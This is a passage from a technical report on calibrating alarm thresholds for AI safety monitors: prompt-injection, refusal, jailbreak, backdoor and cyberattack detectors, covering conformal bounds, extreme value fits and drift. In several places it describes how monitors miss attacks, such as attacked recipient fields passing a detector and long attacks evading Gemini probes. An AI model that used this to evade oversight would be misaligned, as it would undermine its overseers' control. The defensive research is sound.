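| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| Planted instructions | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| Browser tasks | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

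The browser tasks are the clearest case of too little data. The 23 benign tasks were too few to set a threshold at either false-alarm budget, and the probe raised no alarms. Gao does not report this as a false-positive rate of zero, because that would make a switched-off detector look perfect.

A shortage of data also hurt the high-stakes probe, though less visibly. With 69 calibration prompts, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm budget had to be the highest benign score, and the probe detected half of the high-stakes prompts. The threshold for the 10% budget was the third-highest benign score, and it raised false alarms on only 2.0% of the test prompts while detecting 64.6% of the high-stakes prompts. With more benign prompts, Gao could probably have justified that lower threshold under the 5% budget too.

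For refusals, the main problem at the 5% false-alarm budget was that the detector's scores didn't separate refusals from non-refusals well enough. With 372 calibration requests, even a threshold aimed at 5% without the extra margin for confidence would have detected only 74.8% of refusals, below the 80% Gao had required in advance. Some test requests had also appeared in the training data, but removing them changed detection by only about a percentage point.

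The threshold for planted instructions did not keep its expected false-positive rate in the test. Gao set it at the fifth-highest of 100 benign scores, which should give an average false-positive rate of 5.0% and, with 95% confidence, a rate below 8.9%. In the test, 14 of 75 benign cases (18.7%) raised alarms. If the calibration and test cases had been independent draws from one distribution, the probability of 14 or more alarms would have been 0.17%. The agent's tasks differed between the two sets, and benign scores were evidently higher on the new tasks. Several cases can also share one user's task, so the 100 calibration cases may have contained less independent information than the calculation assumes.

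The threshold for the 5% budget, set at the second-highest calibration score, produced no false alarms on the same 75 cases. All 14 false alarms at the lower threshold must therefore have scored between the second-highest and fifth-highest calibration scores. Moving the threshold down three places in the ranking raised the false-positive rate from 0% to 18.7%.

Some of those alarms may have been useful. Each case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same task, and Gao counted it as benign if at least one attempt was harmless. In 31 of the 75 cases, the agent obeyed the planted instructions in another attempt. An alarm on a harmless attempt in such a case is a false positive by Gao's definition, but it may still identify a task on which the agent was vulnerable.

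Bista and colleagues deliberately produced a milder transfer failure. They calibrated BERT's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on legitimate emails from the energy company Enron, then tested it on legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a collection for testing spam filters. The false-positive rate was 2.1%, or about 17 of 801 emails, compared with eight at the 1% target. When the calibration and test emails both came from SpamAssassin, the rate was 1.1%.

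When GPT-4o's threshold was calibrated on SpamAssassin, its lower cut-off met the 1% budget because only 0.8% of legitimate emails exceeded it, but 1.7% did when it was tested on Enron. This happened because GPT-4o's scores take so few values that a modest difference between sources can move the threshold by a whole step. Claude's false-alarm rate stayed at or below 0.8% whichever source was used for calibration, so a change of source doesn't always cause a failure.

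Min and colleagues likewise found that a threshold calibrated on general instructions didn't transfer to an email assistant or to questions about code, and they had to recalibrate on clean emails and clean code questions. The monitor's false-alarm rate still exceeded its 10% target, as it had in the other tests, so matching the source of the calibration data didn't remove the bias in the score.

### High AUROC, few detections

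In Gao's high-stakes setting, adding activations to a classifier that read only the text raised its AUROC only slightly, from 0.940 to 0.957. The activations helped mostly around the alarm threshold. At the 5% budget, they raised detection from 37.8% to 64.2%, while the false-positive rate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Gao's probe with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% false-alarm budget and only four at the 10% budget, with no false alarms at either. The high-stakes figures are cleaner evidence because AUROC and detection are both calculated per prompt.

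The alarm unit can change detection as much as the choice of detector does. Gao recalculated the results for planted instructions with one attempt per case instead of ten. At the 5% budget, the monitor that read only text detected 5 of 14 harmful cases, compared with 2 of 38 for ten attempts. With ten attempts, the threshold has to exceed the highest of several benign scores. The samples are small, and only four of the ten possible choices of a single attempt left enough benign cases to set a threshold, but the results show that an operator can't apply a detection rate from a test with retries to an agent that gets one try.

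Some new detectors have no tested threshold. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) evaluates its detector with curves that cover all thresholds and does not calibrate a specific one. It proves a guarantee for operators who calibrate a threshold themselves, but the guarantee uses the DKW inequality, which is far looser than the binomial rule at low false-positive rates.

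### Groups hidden in an average

In Gao's test with planted instructions, the text-only monitor had an overall false-positive rate of 2.7% at the 5% budget. Both false alarms came from tasks in the messaging program Slack, where the rate was 14.3% (2 of 14 cases). The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 43%, so the test can't establish that Slack users would have a higher false-positive rate than others, or that their rate would stay below 5%.

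*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker example, involving missed attacks. An agent that sends an email fills in fields such as the recipient and the body. Text from a web page may reasonably influence the body, but it should not determine the recipient. The paper's detector scores each field by how much more it resembles untrusted text than the user's request, and blocks fields that score above a threshold. A violation is a field that an attacker changed and the detector did not block.

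GPT-4o-mini's overall violation rate on the InjecAgent benchmark was 2.9% with a single conformal threshold for whole actions and a 10% limit on violations. But the detector let through every attacked "target" field, which decides where a message or payment goes. The overall rate was still low because it also counted the many harmless fields. If a group makes up a share p of all fields and the overall rate is at most α, the group's own rate can be as high as α/p. Target fields were about 12% of the total in the study's main benchmark, so an overall limit of 1% would allow violations in about 8% of them. The same arithmetic applies to false-alarm rates for groups of users.

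Separate thresholds for each kind of field fixed the dilution but caused more false alarms. In recorded runs with six models, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 6.0% with one conformal threshold to zero with separate ones. But the guarantee limited only missed attacks, not false alarms, and the share of harmless fields that the detector changed or blocked rose from 16.4% to 30.6%. If the system rejected every flagged call, the agents completed 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 27.4% under the single threshold and 35.1% with no defence.

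Rare groups again have too little data. Fields that hold passwords or other credentials appeared between 0 and 22 times in each calibration set, but a conformal limit of 1% needs at least 99 examples. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled them with target and command fields. The guarantee covers only the pool as a whole, so credential fields could do worse than the average.

Even with plenty of data, separate thresholds may only replace one inequality between groups with another. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) studies systems that sort requests in many languages into fixed categories. A conformal method lists the categories that remain plausible, and the list is most useful when it has one entry. Setting a separate threshold for each language raised the share of lists containing the right category to the target in every language, on average. However, in one dataset,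 English's lead over the worst language in the share of lists with one entry grew from 30 to 51 percentage points. A safety detector could have a similar problem. If benign messages in one language score unusually high, equalizing false-positive rates requires a higher threshold for that language, which would probably miss more harmful messages.

### No direct comparison of the four rules

No published study appears to have tried the sigma rule, a quantile, a conformal threshold and extreme value theory on the same AI safety detector. The closest studies use other kinds of data. *FourStat* (2026), on anomalies in time series, describes a sigma rule and two methods from extreme value theory, one fitted to the scores above a high cut-off and the other to the highest score in each block of data. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), on changes in data streams, uses extreme value theory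 with an empirical quantile as the baseline, at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. It doesn't test rates too low to estimate directly from its data, where extrapolation ought to have an advantage.

Threshold rules are hard to compare across separate papers because the detectors differ too. In *ByteMark*, for example, the sigma rule worked well when the watermark detector counted each repeated phrase only once. A threshold two standard deviations above the mean flagged 1.9% to 2.4% of human texts in all five collections, close to the predicted 2.28%. But that detector's score is designed to be nearly normally distributed, unlike Claude's eleven phishing scores.

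Comparing detection rates also requires similar false-positive rates. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) reports how many alarms each of its methods actually raised, but does not call them exactly matched because their thresholds are on different scales. The same caution applies to e-valuator's higher detection rate on Mistral's solutions at strict false-alarm limits, because its basic version exceeded those limits.

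A direct comparison would take little compute because all four rules can work from the same saved benign scores. A researcher could apply each rule to one calibration set and measure the results on separate benign and harmful cases, without running the detector again. Newer models would be worth using, since those in these experiments, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, all date from 2025 or earlier. A newer model may separate harmful cases from benign ones better or worse, and may give finer scores than GPT-4o's ten values, though the models' age doesn't affect the ranking argument behind conformal thresholds.

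## Can extreme value theory set a threshold for alarms rarer than the data shows?

Extreme value theory can set a threshold for alarms rarer than the data shows, but that threshold is an estimate and lacks the guarantee of a conformal threshold. On a service with a million benign exchanges a day, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 means ten false alarms a day. A conformal threshold for that rate needs 99,999 benign calibration cases before the detector can raise any alarm, and about 300,000 to give 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. If an operator has 10,000 cases, there is about a 10% chance that any of them scores above the correct threshold.

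Dutch engineers had a similar problem after a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, as Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017) recount in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*. They needed dikes so high that waves would almost never top them, which meant allowing for waves higher than any on record. Extreme value theory uses the highest observed values to estimate how quickly still higher ones become rare.

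### The theorem and the formula

The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem concerns excesses, the amounts by which scores exceed a cut-off u. As u rises towards the highest possible score, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(excess > x) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here ξ is the tail index and σ is a scale, not the standard deviation. When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes e^(−x/σ).

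The theorem requires that the distribution of the highest score, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed distribution as the sample grows. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, note that a large majority of well-known distributions meet this condition. A detector with only a few distinct scores does not meet it. If 1% of benign emails share the highest score, raising the cut-off won't remove those ties, so a smooth curve won't fit the scores above it.

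Even when the condition holds, the curve may fit badly at every cut-off an operator can use. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) shows that the theorem applies, under weak conditions, to scores that measure how improbable a case is under a model. But when Zhou scored text this way, the generalized Pareto curve did not fit at any of three cut-offs.

The practical method is called peaks over threshold:

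1. Choose a cut-off u, such as the score that 2% of the n benign calibration scores exceed.
2. Subtract u from each of the N scores above it.
3. Find the σ and ξ that make these N excesses most probable (a maximum-likelihood fit).
4. Extend the fitted curve to the score that a share α of benign cases should exceed.

For the last step, the share of benign scores above a threshold τ is the share above u, about N/n, times the share of those that also exceed τ. Setting this equal to the budget gives

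(N/n) × (1 + ξ(τ − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) = α

and solving for τ gives

τ = u + (σ/ξ)[(nα/N)^(−ξ) − 1].

When ξ is zero, the formula becomes τ = u + σ ln(N/(nα)).

The same curve can estimate very small p-values. *permApprox* (2026) uses it for permutation tests, which compare a result with results from randomly shuffled data. Without the curve, these tests can't give a p-value much below one divided by the number of shuffles. Similarly, a detector's conformal p-values can't fall below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores.

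### How much the estimate can move

Suppose an operator has 10,000 benign scores, uses the top 200, and estimates σ as 1 and ξ as 0. The standard error of ξ is about 1/√200, or 0.07, so its 95% range is roughly −0.14 to 0.14. The table shows the threshold, measured from u, at the ends and middle of that range.

| Target false-positive rate | Scores expected above the threshold, out of 10,000 | ξ = −0.14 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.14 |
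|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 13.6 |

At a 1% false alarm rate, the uncertainty in ξ hardly matters because the threshold lies among the observed scores. For one false alarm in 100,000, the threshold could be anywhere from u + 4.7 to u + 13.6.

If the operator sets the threshold at u + 7.6 but the true ξ is 0.14, the false-positive rate is 11 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. If the true ξ is −0.14, no benign score can exceed u + 7.1, so there are no false alarms. But the threshold is higher than necessary, and the detector misses harmful cases that score between u + 4.7 and u + 7.6.

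The table somewhat overstates the uncertainty because it holds σ at 1. Samples that overestimate ξ tend to underestimate σ, and the two errors partly cancel. Accounting for this reduces the standard error of the strictest threshold from 2.0 to 1.6.

These calculations also assume that ξ is above −0.5. Siffer and colleagues note that the errors shrink as 1/√N only in that range, and ξ can fall below it when scores have a maximum. A poor fit on a bounded scale can also put the threshold above the maximum, so the detector never raises an alarm. Using logits avoids that problem, and it also removed a spurious power law in Zhou's toxicity scores.

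### Choosing the cut-off

A higher cut-off leaves fewer scores to fit, while a lower one brings in ordinary scores that don't follow the tail's shape. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for robust modeling of heavy-tailed time series* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between variance and bias. In the example, using the top 50 scores instead of the top 200 would double the standard error of ξ to 0.14.

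Starting the tail fit at too low a score can make the alarm threshold inaccurate, even with unlimited data. Suppose scores are normally distributed and the target is one alarm per 100,000 scores. A generalized Pareto curve with the same mean and variance as the excesses in the top 2% of scores sets the threshold slightly too low, so the actual rate is 1.5 per 100,000. Fitting the top 10% in the same way gives 4.6 per 100,000.

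One way to choose a cut-off is to plot the average excess above each candidate. The plot is a straight line where the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ below 1. The line is flat for an exponential tail, rises for a power law and falls for a bounded tail. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) recommends this plot along with refitting ξ at several cut-offs. It also warns against a naive Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the data and the fitted curve. The test passes too easily because the curve was fitted to the same data.

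Correlation between neighbouring scores is another source of error. If the 200 highest scores come from 20 conversations, and the scores within each conversation are nearly equal, there are only about 20 independent values. The standard error of ξ is then 0.22 instead of 0.07, and the range for the strictest threshold widens to between u + 2.2 and u + 62. Declustering, a common remedy, keeps only the highest score from each run of neighbouring high scores. If a detector counts alarms per conversation, it is simpler to use each conversation's highest score throughout, so that n and N both count conversations.

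### Why the result is not a bound

The theorem describes a limit, but every real fit uses a finite sample and a cut-off below that limit. Suppose one benign exchange in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, perhaps a toxicologist's case notes, that scores far above everything else. A calibration set of 10,000 exchanges has a 37% chance of containing none of these. In that case, the scores may fit the curve perfectly and give a threshold meant to produce one false alarm in 100,000, but the true rate will be about 11 in 100,000.

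Refining the fit cannot rule this out. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025) point out in *Extreme Conformal Prediction* that finite-sample bounds beyond the range of the data are impossible without further assumptions about the distribution. Spotorno and colleagues call the fitted threshold an operating point, "not a certified false-alarm guarantee".

They advise testing the threshold once on untouched data and reporting the false-alarm rate with an uncertainty interval. For very rare alarms, this test needs a lot of data. If 10,000 held-out benign cases raise no alarm, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below 0.03%, which is 30 times the target of one in 100,000. Confirming the target takes about 300,000 such cases without an alarm, which is enough data to set the threshold by the binomial rule instead of the extreme value fit.

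### SPOT and DSPOT

Many detectors that use extreme value theory today follow SPOT, the streaming algorithm that Siffer and colleagues introduced for network traffic, stock prices and similar data. SPOT fits the curve to about 1,000 starting values and then treats each new value in one of three ways:

- If the value exceeds the threshold, SPOT raises an alarm and leaves the value out of later fits.
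- If it lies between the cut-off and the threshold, SPOT adds it to the stored excesses, refits the curve and updates the threshold.
- If it is below the cut-off, SPOT only adds one to the count of values seen.

The algorithm needs little memory because it stores only the excesses. But a starting set of 1,000 is small for a tail fit. With a cut-off at the top 2%, there are only 20 excesses, so the standard error of ξ is again 0.22.

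Leaving alarms out of the fit keeps attacks from distorting it, but also removes false alarms, which are the highest benign scores. With a cut-off at the top 2% and a target of 0.1%, SPOT would discard the highest 5% of benign excesses, making the tail look lighter than it is and lowering the threshold. At a target of one in 100,000, it would discard only one excess in 2,000, so the bias would be small.

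SPOT assumes that values are independent and that their distribution never changes, although Siffer and colleagues present it as making no assumption about the distribution. Their second algorithm, DSPOT, relaxes the second assumption by running SPOT on the difference between each value and a local average, so it can follow a gradual rise in all scores. Subtracting the average doesn't help if the scores become more spread out or the tail becomes heavier while the average stays the same.

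In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) build on this approach to monitor spacecraft. They fit the top 2% of scores each month to set a threshold for a 1% target, but use the empirical quantile if there are fewer than 30 excesses. They state that the target isn't a guaranteed false-positive rate. On two European Space Agency missions, the system correctly left 97.7% and 80.1% of normal data unflagged, which implies false-positive rates of 2.3% and 19.9%.

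The curve probably contributed little to this excess, because a 1% threshold lies well within the top 2% of scores. Other parts of the system could have caused it. The system sets the threshold from the previous month's data, changes it by at most 5% a month, and merges alarms less than six hours apart into one event.

### Joining the fit to conformal prediction

Pasche and colleagues tried to recover some of the reliability of conformal prediction. They wanted to put an upper limit on a quantity such as tomorrow's river flow, so a day when the flow exceeds the limit is the equivalent of a false alarm. When α is so small that the ordinary conformal threshold is infinite, they use a deliberately cautious threshold from a generalized Pareto fit.

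Their method splits the allowed false alarm probability in half. For a target of one in 100,000, the operator estimates the score that one benign case in 200,000 exceeds, computes a 99.9995% confidence interval for it and uses the upper end as the threshold. A false alarm then requires either that a new benign case scores above the true one-in-200,000 score or that the upper end of the interval lies below that score. Each has a probability of at most one in 200,000, so the probability of a false alarm is at most one in 100,000.

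This argument holds only if the confidence interval misses the true value in at most one of every 200,000 calibration sets, but the interval comes from the same large-sample approximation as the fit. The argument is also more conservative than necessary, because it counts a slightly low threshold as if every benign case would raise an alarm, when the false-positive rate would be only a little too high.

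In simulations, Pasche and colleagues used 1,000, 3,163 or 10,000 calibration scores, fitted the top 5% and set target exceedance rates from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000. They repeated each setting 100 times. With heavy-tailed data, small samples and strict targets, scores exceeded the threshold too often when it came from the plain Pareto estimate, without the confidence interval.

The best of the cautious versions used a profile-likelihood interval, which keeps every threshold that fits the data nearly as well as the best one. When the underlying forecasts were ideal, it met the target on average in every setting. With forecasts from a neural network, it fell slightly short only for the strictest target with the largest sample. With normally distributed data, all the cautious versions set higher thresholds than necessary. The calculation also failed numerically in 85% of repetitions with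 1,000 scores and the strictest target, but never with 10,000 scores.

They then forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of daily data for calibration and 38 for testing. They gave more weight to calibration days from the same season, because floods are more common in late spring and summer. At the strictest level, where limits should be exceeded on one day in 10,000, ordinary conformal limits were infinite. The new limits were finite and were exceeded fewer times than the 1.4 expected. This is weak evidence, since limits exceeded twice as often as intended would still have a 23% chance of at most one exceedance in the test. The test also stopped at 1999 because the river's behaviour changed markedly afterwards.

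### Tests against simpler rules

The tests of fitted thresholds, like the simulations and river forecasts above, come from outside language-model safety. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* (Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues, 2024) is the closest direct comparison with simpler rules. It compares ways of setting the cut-off for COVID-19 antibody tests, where a false positive is a blood sample without antibodies that tests positive. The study simulated 10,000 data sets per setting, each with 50 or 200 negative samples.

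At a target false-positive rate of 5%, the empirical quantile performed well. At 0.5%, the Pareto fit had the least bias, and rules that assumed a normal distribution were considerably off. With 50 samples, the empirical quantile can't go above the highest score, and a threshold there has an average false-positive rate of 1/51, or about 2%, which is four times the 0.5% target.

Their Pareto fit was simpler than usual because it fixed ξ at zero. The threshold is then u plus the average excess times ln(N/(nα)). With 50 samples and a cut-off at the top 10%, there are only five excesses, which is enough for a rough average but far too few to estimate ξ. Fixing ξ avoids a noisy estimate but assumes an exponential tail. That assumption worked for these antibody scores, but it would set the threshold too low for scores with a power-law tail.

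On the real samples for one of the antibody tests, the Pareto threshold with a target false positive rate of 0.5% flagged about 1% of negative samples and 27% of positive ones. The normal rule flagged 3% of negative samples and 77% of positive ones. The version with the median and MAD flagged 9% of negative samples, 18 times the target, as expected with skewed scores.

*Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* measured the false-alarm rates of fitted thresholds on seven public data sets. Its detector fits a mixture of normal distributions to ordinary data and gives high scores to improbable cases. The table shows averages over five random splits of the data.

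| Data | Dimensions | Actual rate, 1% target | Actual rate, 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web connections | 3 | 0.96% | 0.01% |
| Email connections | 3 | 1.06% | 0.07% |
| Mammograms | 6 | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| Space shuttle readings | 9 | 1.14% | 0.09% |
| Pen-written digits | 16 | 1.12% | 0.16% |
| Satellite images | 36 | 1.78% | 0.38% |
| Scanned digits | 64 | 4.13% | 1.21% |

The thresholds were close to a 1% target on the first five data sets but less consistent at 0.1%. On scanned digits, the detector exceeded the 0.1% target twelvefold. The paper attributes the failures to the difficulty of modelling data with many dimensions. The thresholds were also set using the mixture model's own training cases, so they were probably too low, like those of Min and colleagues' monitor. An empirical quantile of the same scores would have the same bias, so these failures aren't evidence against the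 Pareto curve itself.

### Limits on missed attacks

An operator might instead want to miss almost no harmful cases. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) study miss rates below one divided by the number of harmful examples. A threshold just below the lowest-scoring harmful example would catch all the known ones, but a new one could score lower. They therefore add a safety margin, which for a detector means lowering the threshold further.

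With m harmful examples, the method takes roughly the √m lowest scores and computes β, their average distance from the next lowest score. If the tail appears exponential, the margin is −β ln(1 − Q), where Q is a chosen confidence level, which gives about 3β for Q = 0.95. If the tail appears bounded, the method estimates the lowest possible harmful score and puts the threshold there.

The theory assumes that the tail approaches the Pareto shape quickly and that it isn't a power law, because a power law would make the margin too wide to be useful. Even the lognormal distribution fails the first assumption. Gruffaz and colleagues say the assumptions are hard or impossible to check, and treat the theory mainly as motivation.

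In a comparison with standard classifiers on credit-card fraud, corruption and two cancer-screening datasets, the method performed well on the ratio of correctly cleared cases to missed ones. But the data can't confirm such low miss rates. The fraud data had 492 positive cases, or about 98 in each of the five test portions, so a single miss in one portion is a miss rate of about 1%. The method is also sensitive to labelling errors, because one harmless conversation wrongly labelled harmful could have the lowest score in the harmful set and pull the threshold far down.

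### When the fit is worth using

Suppose the tail is exponential with σ = 1, and an operator again fits the top 200 of 10,000 benign scores. The table compares the standard errors of the conformal and fitted thresholds.

| Target false-positive rate | Conformal threshold | Fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.01% | 1.28 | 0.73 |
| 0.001% | Not available | 1.60 |

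At 1%, the conformal threshold is the better choice, because the fit has almost no advantage and a small bias from a poor cut-off would outweigh it. At 0.1%, the gain from the fit is still modest, and using it means giving up the conformal guarantee. The fit becomes attractive around 0.01%, where the conformal threshold depends on a single score. At 0.001%, only the fit gives a finite threshold, but a standard error of 1.6 means that the false-positive rate could easily be five times too high or too low. These are best-case figures because they assume that the curve has the right shape.

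If the scores are saturated, tied or drawn from a mixture of different kinds of traffic, fitting an extreme value distribution may only add error. The fit also can't correct a bias in the calibration scores.

For a busy chat service, collecting more data is usually better than extrapolating. A service with a million exchanges a day would collect 300,000 scores in a few hours. Someone would have to review the highest scores before setting the threshold, because if one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the sample includes about 30 harmful exchanges, enough to raise the threshold substantially. Extrapolation makes more sense when the alarm unit is a whole agent task and each benign example takes hours to produce. Even then, the upper end of a confidence interval is a safer threshold against false alarms than the fitted value, provided the detector still catches enough harmful tasks at that level.

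## What happens to each threshold when ordinary traffic changes?

When ordinary traffic changes, a threshold computed from old benign scores can produce too many false alarms or too few. None of the four rules prevents this, because each sets a threshold that stays fixed when the scores shift. How much the false-positive rate changes depends on what changed in the traffic and how quickly scores become rarer around the threshold.

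### What can change

The simplest change is in who uses the service. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of benign messages. A group of security researchers then joins and sends 2% of the benign messages, and the detector wrongly flags 20% of theirs. The overall false-positive rate rises to 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 0.5%, although the rate for everyone else is still 0.1%.

A new kind of task can shift the scores and make them more variable. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for backdoors using speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. It treats an unusually low acceptance rate as a possible sign of a backdoor. On harmless mathematics and code, the two models mostly agree because there are few sensible next tokens. Summaries can continue in many ways, so their acceptance rates are lower and more variable, and a threshold set on mathematics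 would probably flag many harmless summaries. The score could still detect backdoors in summarization, with an AUROC of 0.874 on single queries.

The source of the prompts matters even when the task is the same. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% rate, but these flagged up to 23.6% of real users' prompts. They call a threshold's ability to keep its rate on a new benign source "calibration transfer". It also failed in the work of Bista and colleagues and of Gao, where thresholds exceeded their targets on emails and agent tasks.

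Researchers have studied new languages and agent tools less, but both could plausibly shift benign scores. Many languages need more tokens than English for the same sentence, so a probe that takes the highest token score has more chances of a high score. A detector trained mostly on English may also score unfamiliar text erratically. An agent's tool results contain error logs, shell commands and web pages that rarely appear in chat, and some of these look like attacks. Agents also take more steps per task, so the false-positive rate per task can rise even if the rate per step doesn't.

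### A bound on the damage

The conformal guarantee relies on a new benign case being equally likely to take any place in the ranking. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, this stops being true when the new case comes from a different distribution. The damage is limited if the old and new distributions are close. Their total variation distance, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. "This case scores above the threshold" is one such event, so for any fixed threshold the new false-positive rate is at most ε higher than the old one. Averaging over calibration sets gives the bound that Bista and colleagues state:

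average false-positive rate ≤ α + ε.

This guarantee is weak when the target is low. With α = 0.1% and ε = 1%, the bound on the false alarm rate is 1.1%, eleven times the target. The actual rate can come close to that bound. If 1% of the new traffic is harmless messages that always score above the threshold, and the rest is unchanged, the rate is 1.099%.

For other changes, the bound is far higher than the actual false-positive rate. Raising normally distributed scores by half a standard deviation gives an ε of 19.7%. If the false-positive rate was 0.1% before the change, the bound on the new rate is 19.8%, but the actual new rate is only 0.48%.

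An operator also can't easily estimate ε. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without the densities of the two distributions. Anyone with enough new benign cases to show that ε is below 0.1% could measure the new false-positive rate directly.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that only the distance between the distributions of scores matters, so a change in vocabulary that doesn't change the scores does no harm. This distance is never larger than the distance between the distributions of inputs and may be much smaller. The theorem also covers calibration cases from several distributions, such as successive months of traffic, although its simplest form for independent cases doubles the distance term.

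*Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) builds the expected drift into the threshold. It allows a share ρ of cases to change in any way and all other scores to move by at most a fixed amount. Apart from a small-sample correction, the operator sets the threshold for a false-alarm rate of α − ρ, then raises it by that fixed amount. For normal scores and a 0.1% target, allowing for a rise of half a standard deviation moves the threshold from 3.09 to 3.59 standard deviations above the mean, so the detector misses some cases it would otherwise catch. The operator has to guess both ρ and the size of the shift, and ρ must be smaller than α, so at a 0.1% target the method tolerates almost no new kinds of traffic.

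### The same drift with different tails

Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that exactly 0.1% of benign scores exceed it. The table shows the false-positive rate after either of two changes. The first adds half a standard deviation to every score. The second multiplies every score's distance from the mean (for the normal distribution) or from zero (for the other two) by 1.25.

| Shape of benign scores | After a rise of half a standard deviation | After a 25% increase in scale |
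|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.48% | 0.67% |
| Exponential | 0.16% | 0.40% |
| Power law, ξ = 0.5 | Not defined | 0.16% |

The alarm rate rises most under the normal distribution because its tail is steepest at the threshold. The share of scores above 2.59 standard deviations from the mean is almost five times the share above 3.09, so a rise of half a standard deviation in the scores makes alarms almost five times as frequent at a threshold of 3.09. In an exponential tail, the same rise multiplies the alarm rate by e^0.5, or 1.65, wherever the threshold is. In a power law, a 25% increase in scale multiplies the rate by 1.25^(1/ξ), which is 1.56 here.

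A power law with ξ = 0.5 has infinite variance, so a shift of half a standard deviation is undefined for it. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom (ξ = 1/3) has finite variance and can be used instead. The shift raises its false alarm rate to only 0.13%.

A heavier tail can therefore make a correctly placed threshold less sensitive to drift. But it also makes the threshold harder to place correctly and puts it further above ordinary scores, where it misses more harm. The advantage disappears if a new kind of benign message scores above the threshold, because these messages add the same number of false alarms whatever the shape of the old tail.

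When scores are normally distributed, an upward shift multiplies the false-positive rate by a larger factor if the target rate is stricter. If scores rise by half a standard deviation, the rate is multiplied by 2.5 for a 5% target, by 3.4 for a 1% target, and by 8.3 for a 0.001% target.

Two rules that give the same threshold will have the same false-positive rate after any change in traffic. A rule can help only if it sets a higher threshold to begin with. With 999 benign scores and a 1% budget, the binomial rule for 95% confidence gives an average false-positive rate of 0.5%, which leaves some room for drift. If the scores are normally distributed, a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation uses up that room. A sigma rule or a tail fit that mistakenly sets the threshold equally high gives the same protection and misses just as much harm.

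### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Longer prompts can push benign scores up or down, depending on how a probe combines its token scores. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks, using 3,175 short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They chose each threshold to minimize a weighted error on short validation prompts, counting the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as much as the share of attacks missed.

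Every test set differed by design from the training and validation data. For example, the ordinary validation prompts were not about coding, while the ordinary test prompts all were. The long benign prompts were coding requests surrounded by whole software repositories, and they averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The table shows some of the results. "Security chats" are harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. A head is one of several sets of learned weights whose outputs the probe adds up.

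| Probe | False positives, short prompts | False positives, long prompts | False positives, security chats | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Same training, maxima in use | 1.9% | 44.0% | 70.5% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Trained with maxima | 0.3% | 7.8% | 3.3% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Trained with maxima, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.8% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
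| Averages in ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Found by AlphaEvolve | 0.1% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

In the paper's results, the excess alarms on long contexts came from probes that take maxima. According to the paper's text, attention probes raise too many alarms on these contexts, but the results show the opposite for the standard attention probe.

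Three changes helped. The first was to use ten-token windows, the design Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments. The second came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. The third was to train on long prompts, but this made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory.

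No design was best on every test. The window probe had more false positives on security chats than the standard attention probe, but the percentages are consistent with a test set of only 61 conversations, so differences of a few points mean little. Detectors that aren't probes can also miss more attacks when the attacks are long. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted to act as a classifier, missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

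A separate threshold for long prompts might help some of the weaker probes. It could restore the false-positive rate of the probes that take maxima, and a lower threshold could let the averaging probe catch more attacks, provided long attacks still score higher than long benign prompts.

### A new version of the monitored model

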